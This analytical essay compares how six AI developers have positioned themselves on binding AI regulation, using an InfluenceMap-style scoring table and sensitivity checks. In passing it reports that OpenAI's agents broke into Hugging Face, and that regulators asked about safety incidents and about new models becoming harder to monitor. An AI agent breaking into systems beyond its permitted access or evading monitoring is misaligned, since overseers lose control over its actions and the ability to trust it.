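This explanation fits the history of the Act well. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all tried to lighten the high-risk rules while legislators could still change them, then signed the code once the duties were about to apply. It also fits OpenAI's August 2025 letter to California, in which the company asked the state to treat signatories of the EU code as compliant.

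The same reasoning makes Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 weaker evidence that the company supports binding regulation. By September 2025 the EU already required much of what the bill would require, so the bill would have added few new constraints on Anthropic even if the company had wanted to abandon its voluntary practices.

But neither Google nor Microsoft endorsed SB 53, which they should have found just as easy to support if only the cost of compliance mattered. They may have disliked having a second regulator, or feared that one state law would lead to one in every state. Either way, a company that accepts a duty in Europe may still resist it in the United States.

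The explanation also does not account for support for duties that go beyond European law. According to CSIS, the Act does not require third-party evaluations. The code calls for them but allows exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI still endorsed Illinois's yearly audit, and Anthropic endorsed the Massachusetts evaluations. Massachusetts would make outside evaluation more frequent and harder to avoid for developers that had signed the code, though it would not be a completely new burden for them.

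Meta's refusal is the other exception, since Meta must obey the Act too. It may have expected the EU to weaken the law under pressure from Washington, in which case promising early to comply fully would have made little sense. The omnibus partly confirmed that expectation for high-risk uses, but not for frontier models.

Enforcement is starting to provide better evidence than signatures. The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for a Chinese business news site.

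*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It wants to know how many there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A full answer could expose either company to an order or a fine, so how much each one discloses will test its support for oversight more than signing the code did.

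## How can the records be turned into a fair comparison of companies?

A writer could make Anthropic look like the only supporter of regulation, or like a company that privately undermined it, by choosing which acts to mention. A fair comparison looks for the same acts at every company and scores them on the same scale. Researchers have tried several ways of measuring corporate positions, most thoroughly on climate policy.

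### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, has scored companies on climate policy since 2015. In September 2024 it covered about 600 companies and 300 trade associations, according to its *LobbyMap Methodology*. Its analysts collect public evidence, such as responses to government consultations, executives' statements and documents released under freedom of information laws. They score each item from −2 for outright opposition to +2 for strong support. Under InfluenceMap's scoring guidelines, a statement supporting renewable energy legislation gets +1, while an action such as writing to a policymaker in support of emissions standards gets +2.

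Each score measures the company's position against an outside benchmark. For general positions, the benchmark comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. For a specific bill, InfluenceMap uses the government's own proposal until corporate lobbying has moved it significantly away from its original intent.

That rule would matter for AI. For example, Anthropic's letter on California's SB 1047 looks like nearly full support when compared with the August 2024 text, but only partial support when compared with the July text, which Anthropic had asked the bill's author to weaken.

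InfluenceMap combines the items into a score from 0 to 100. Consultation responses and executives' statements carry the most weight, and positions on particular policies outweigh general ones. Newer evidence counts for more, and InfluenceMap excludes anything over five years old. A score above 75 means broad support for climate policy in line with the science, and a score below 50 means opposition that increases as the score falls.

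If InfluenceMap's analysts find no evidence in one kind of source, they mark it "not scored" and share its weight among the others. Suppose four kinds of source each provide 25% of a company's score on carbon taxes. If two of them contain no evidence, the other two count for 50% each. This avoids treating silence as opposition, but a company's score can then depend on a handful of documents. InfluenceMap therefore also measures how intensely each company lobbies, in either direction, and gives no overall score to companies with an intensity below 5 out of 100.

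Trade associations get scores too, and those scores affect their members' grades. The effect is larger for a company with a seat on the association's board and smaller for one that publicly disagrees with the association's climate position. In California, associations that Google and Meta belong to objected to SB 53. The same method would count those objections, which a list of company letters misses.

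InfluenceMap acknowledges that it cannot see private meetings and does not measure how far any one company changed a decision. Its method is also harder to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of the IPCC to say which policies are needed. The ladder of positions can serve as a substitute when the question is whether a company supports binding rules, but it ranks rules only by strictness and does not assess whether they are wise.

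### What interviews and public comments can measure

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts who were congressional staff, academics, or people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The experts looked at a list of ways the industry might influence American policy and said which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten and control of information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important, but the interviews took place two years before AI super PACs spent more than $70 million on the midterms.

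Most interviewees feared that the industry would secure weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to make their existing practices law, so that they avoid new compliance costs while competitors have to meet the same standard. This motive is the commercial explanation for Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53.

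Two of the four researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. The researchers described agreement as very high but gave no figure. The sample was small and not random, and they did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. More importantly for a comparison, they counted channels of influence, not companies, so their results cannot be used to rank Google against Meta.

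Wei and colleagues also wrote that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cited press reports, including Perrigo's article on OpenAI's 2022 paper to the EU, so their statement doesn't independently confirm what Perrigo found, and a careful scorer would count the evidence only once.

Federal agencies must invite public comments on most proposed rules. A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Trade associations cited about two-thirds more sources than businesses did, and more than three times as many legal sources. The researchers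 suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing informally and associations making the legal case.

They also tested whether companies mainly cite themselves, and found that businesses did not stand out from other commenters. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

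These numbers are weak evidence of what the companies wanted, because the researchers did not record whether a comment with 50 citations supported audits or opposed any regulation. They still call businesses "issue advocates", a term for people who narrow the choice to the policy they prefer, but a count of citations isn't enough to support that label. Their business category also covers every kind of company, so it doesn't separate frontier developers from the rest.

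### An index that grades the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a published score for AI developers' politics. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. One of the index's 37 indicators covers "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", including public statements, testimony and participation in coalitions.

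Policy engagement is one of ten indicators that share a single grade for information sharing. Anthropic received a B+ in that area, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Microsoft was not among the nine companies graded. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. With equal weights, policy engagement would have made up a tenth of the information sharing grade and less than 2% of the overall grade. The other indicators include publishing the instructions given to models and answering the institute's own survey, so a company could earn a good grade for information sharing while opposing every bill.

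The written findings are more useful here. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

Other scorecards are openly subjective. Stein-Perlman (2025), who tracked companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, called his scores and weights "largely judgment calls". Such judgments are acceptable if readers can see them and others can change them.

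### A procedure that others can repeat

InfluenceMap's method can be reduced to five steps for a comparison of six companies:

1. Write down a rule for choosing acts, and list every act that fits it before scoring any.
2. Score each act from −2 to +2 by placing what the company asked for on the ladder of positions.
3. Give each act a weight of 1. Add 1 if a company with the opposite aim would have lost something substantial by doing the same thing, and another 1 if the company committed itself on a particular text or duty.
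4. Record silence with its own symbol, not as a zero.
5. Give a second person descriptions of the acts without the companies' names, and ask them to score the acts independently.

The scale works as follows.

| Score | What the company did |
|---|---|
| +2 | Backed compulsory audits or a stricter rule |
| +1 | Backed a duty to disclose, backed a stricter rule after weakening it, or defended existing duties against removal |
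| 0 | Took a mixed or unclear position |
| −1 | Asked for a weaker duty, or refused part of a scheme that already applied |
| −2 | Tried to stop a rule or remove duties without a binding replacement |

The company's result is the weighted average of its scores, which is the sum of each score times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights.

The table below includes published bills, laws and official codes affecting frontier developers, from August 2024 to October 2026, if at least one of the six companies took a position while the outcome was open. It also includes donations to the two main federal election networks and any bill that a developer drafted itself. It leaves out speeches, essays and voluntary pledges, so Dario Amodei's proposals for pacing AI don't appear. The FRONTIER Act is also left out because none of the six companies has a known position on it.

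Choosing this rule after reading the evidence is a weakness, because anyone who knows the record can shape a rule to favour the result they expect. The best protection is to include acts the rule leaves out and see whether the result changes.

### The six developers on ten acts

Each cell shows the score times the weight. S, for silence, means the sources named in earlier sections contain no position of the company's own. The averages exclude the two disputed cells for now.

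| Act | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, August 2024 | +1 × 3 | −2 × 3 | −2 × 3 | −2 × 3 | S | +2 × 3 |
| Federal moratorium on state laws, mid-2025 | +1 × 3 | S | S | S | S | S |
| New York RAISE Act, June to December 2025 | 0 × 1 | −1 × 3 | S | S | S | S |
| EU code of practice, summer 2025 | +1 × 2 | +1 × 2 | +1 × 2 | −1 × 3 | +1 × 2 | +1 × 2 |
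| California SB 53, August to September 2025 | +1 × 2 | −1 × 2 | S | S | S | S |
| Illinois SB 3444 on liability, April 2026 | +1 × 3 | −1 × 3 | S | S | S | S |
| Illinois SB 315 on audits, spring 2026 | +2 × 3 | +2 × 3 | S | S | S | S |
| Massachusetts evaluations, July to August 2026 | +2 × 3 | −1 × 3 | −1 × 3 | S | S | S |
| Federal election networks, 2025 to 2026 | +1 × 2 | Disputed | S | S | S | S |
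| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked October 2026 | Disputed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Acts scored | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted average | +1.23 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −1.50 | +1.00 | +1.60 |

OpenAI's weighted scores add up to −9 and its weights to 19, so its weighted average is −0.47. Its endorsement of the Illinois audits, its only strongly positive act, offsets its opposition to SB 1047.

Anthropic scores 0 on the RAISE Act because it took no position on the strict version and complained about how broad that version was. Its praise when the bill was signed came too late to count. Its election gifts score +1 rather than +2 because the group it funded campaigned mainly for transparency. Signing the EU code has a weight of 2 because signatories had to obey the underlying law anyway, while Meta's refusal to sign has a weight of 3 because it brought closer scrutiny. Musk's post on SB 1047 counts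 as xAI's position because he controls the company.

No second person has scored this table, so its numbers are provisional. Two coders would probably disagree on some cells. For example, a strict coder might give Anthropic −1 on the RAISE Act, which would lower the company's average to +1.18. Hiding company names from coders also works poorly for well-known actions, since most people who follow AI politics would recognise a $40 million gift.

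Researchers usually report agreement between coders as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of the cells and would have agreed on 35% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. When Tran and colleagues compared how four people marked citations in a sample of comments, they got 0.71 for the location of each citation and 1.00 for its type. Judging whether a company's letter is mixed or hostile is harder than locating a citation, so a kappa near 0.7 would be a good result here.

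### Do the disputed acts change the order?

The first dispute is whether Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future count as OpenAI's. If they do, they score −2, because the network asks for a national framework without naming any duty. Their weight is 2, because they were costly but not tied to any particular text.

The second is how to read Anthropic's leaked draft. The draft would have required outside evaluation and let a court block a model, so it scores +2 if it counts as support for binding rules. But it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, so it scores −1 if it counts as an attempt to weaken those rules. The weight is 3 in both cases, so that only the interpretation changes.

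| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both disputed acts left out | +1.23 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −1.50 |
| Brockman's gifts count as OpenAI's | +1.23 | −0.62 | −0.88 | −1.50 |
| Draft counts as support | +1.32 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −1.50 |
| Draft counts as weakening | +0.96 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −1.50 |
| Brockman's gifts count, and draft counts as weakening | +0.96 | −0.62 | −0.88 | −1.50 |

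The order of these four companies stays the same throughout, and ignoring the weights doesn't change it either. Anthropic still leads, with an average of +0.63, if the draft counts as weakening and the two acts on which Anthropic scored highest are removed.

OpenAI's place above Google is much less secure, because it could depend on how one letter is scored. In its letter objecting to the Massachusetts bill, Google pointed to a real gap in the testing standards, so another coder might score the letter 0. Google would then average −0.50, which would put it ahead of OpenAI if Brockman's gifts count toward OpenAI's score and behind if they don't.

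### Why xAI comes first

By the table's averages, xAI is the strongest supporter of binding rules, and Microsoft is well ahead of OpenAI. Neither result deserves much confidence, because xAI's average depends on a post by Musk and one signed chapter of the EU code, and Microsoft's on a single signature. InfluenceMap would probably withhold a score from companies with so little evidence.

Another option is to score each silence as 0, with a typical weight of 2. Anthropic then leads with +1.23, followed by xAI at +0.42, Microsoft at +0.11, Google at −0.35, OpenAI at −0.39 and Meta at −0.45. Google moves ahead of OpenAI without any new evidence about either company, because it said nothing about six of the acts. If Brockman's gifts also count, OpenAI drops to −0.57 and finishes last, below Meta, which has endorsed none of the American bills.

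Scoring silence as zero therefore rewards companies for keeping quiet. It also conflicts with the earlier probability calculation, in which silence on a safety bill counted against a company. But leaving silence out lets one friendly act represent a company's whole record, so the number of acts scored should always appear beside the average.

Anthropic ranks above OpenAI, Google and Meta in every version of the scoring. The order of those three depends on how the scorer treats a company's silence. There is too little evidence to rank xAI or Microsoft.

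### Quiet companies and private lobbying

A company can lobby heavily while saying little in public about safety bills. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most on federal AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). But together they account for only six of the 24 scored cells in the table, while Anthropic and OpenAI account for 16, so there is less public evidence of what the top three spenders want from safety bills.

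The table also leaves out some election money. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that Meta's super PACs planned to spend $65 million, more than Anthropic's two gifts combined. The table omits this money because it went to state politics and its connection to frontier models is unclear. Scoring it −1 with a weight of 2 would raise Meta's average from −1.50 to −1.38. The average measures how hostile a company's typical act was, not how much the company did, so any act milder than its usual conduct raises the average.

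Leaks also distort the comparison. Anthropic's draft bill is in the table because someone leaked it to a reporter, while the other five companies may have circulated better or worse drafts that never leaked, or none at all. The fairest approach is to calculate the result with and without leaked documents, as in the first row of the sensitivity table.

Freedom of information requests can be just as uneven. Perrigo obtained OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines. The table starts too late to include OpenAI's paper. Adding it at −1 with a weight of 3 would lower OpenAI's average to −0.55 but leave its rivals' papers unscored.

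### Sources with allies

The organisations that watch AI companies have their own commitments. One of the seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index was Sneha Revanur, the founder and president of Encode. Encode sponsored SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, and Encode's general counsel attacked Anthropic's draft. The institute said it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Revanur may have graded both companies fairly, but individual grades are confidential and reviewers graded only some areas, so outsiders cannot check whether she graded the companies' policy work or how.

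Industry-friendly sources have ties as well. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* appeared in a newsletter whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The newsletter disclosed this and took its spending figures from Bloomberg, so the connection is no reason to doubt them. The connection would matter more if the newsletter had judged whether Anthropic's bills were sensible.

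Some commentators reach a verdict before there is much evidence. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, appeared within weeks of Leading the Future's announcement and predicted that the network would presumably be deceptive. It rated Anthropic's policy recommendations as better for safety than other companies' but criticized them for not including "real regulation". A scorer can use the dated facts in such a post and ignore the opinions.

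Academic work can also start from a conclusion. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed two years earlier did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Conditions may have changed in those two years, but the researchers also used different methods, so the contrast doesn't show a trend.

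Even simple labels can mislead. Gage points out that a tracker of election spending divides AI super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", which puts groups funded by Anthropic and its staff in the same category as groups that want to make AI money politically toxic.

Scores are also used for advocacy. When InfluenceMap ranked 70 companies and 30 trade associations based in the EU, the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Corporate Leaders Groups top InfluenceMap ranking* publicised the result for the business group that came first, with 92 points. A ranking of AI developers would be used the same way, which is another reason to publish every cell and not just the final order.

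### Companies with short records

Anthropic registered to lobby the federal government only in March 2024, and xAI is a younger company. Google, Microsoft and Meta have lobbied on technology for much longer, so a long enough window would include positions they took on privacy or competition before frontier AI existed. Starting every company's record in August 2024 avoids this but leaves every record short. A company that has dealt with three years of AI bills has had little chance to show what it does when its circumstances change.

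Nearly all of Anthropic's record dates from before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the table cannot show whether the company will keep backing stricter rules now that outside shareholders can see what those rules cost. The next scorer can test that by adding Anthropic's positions on bills introduced in 2027, using the same scoring rule and weights.
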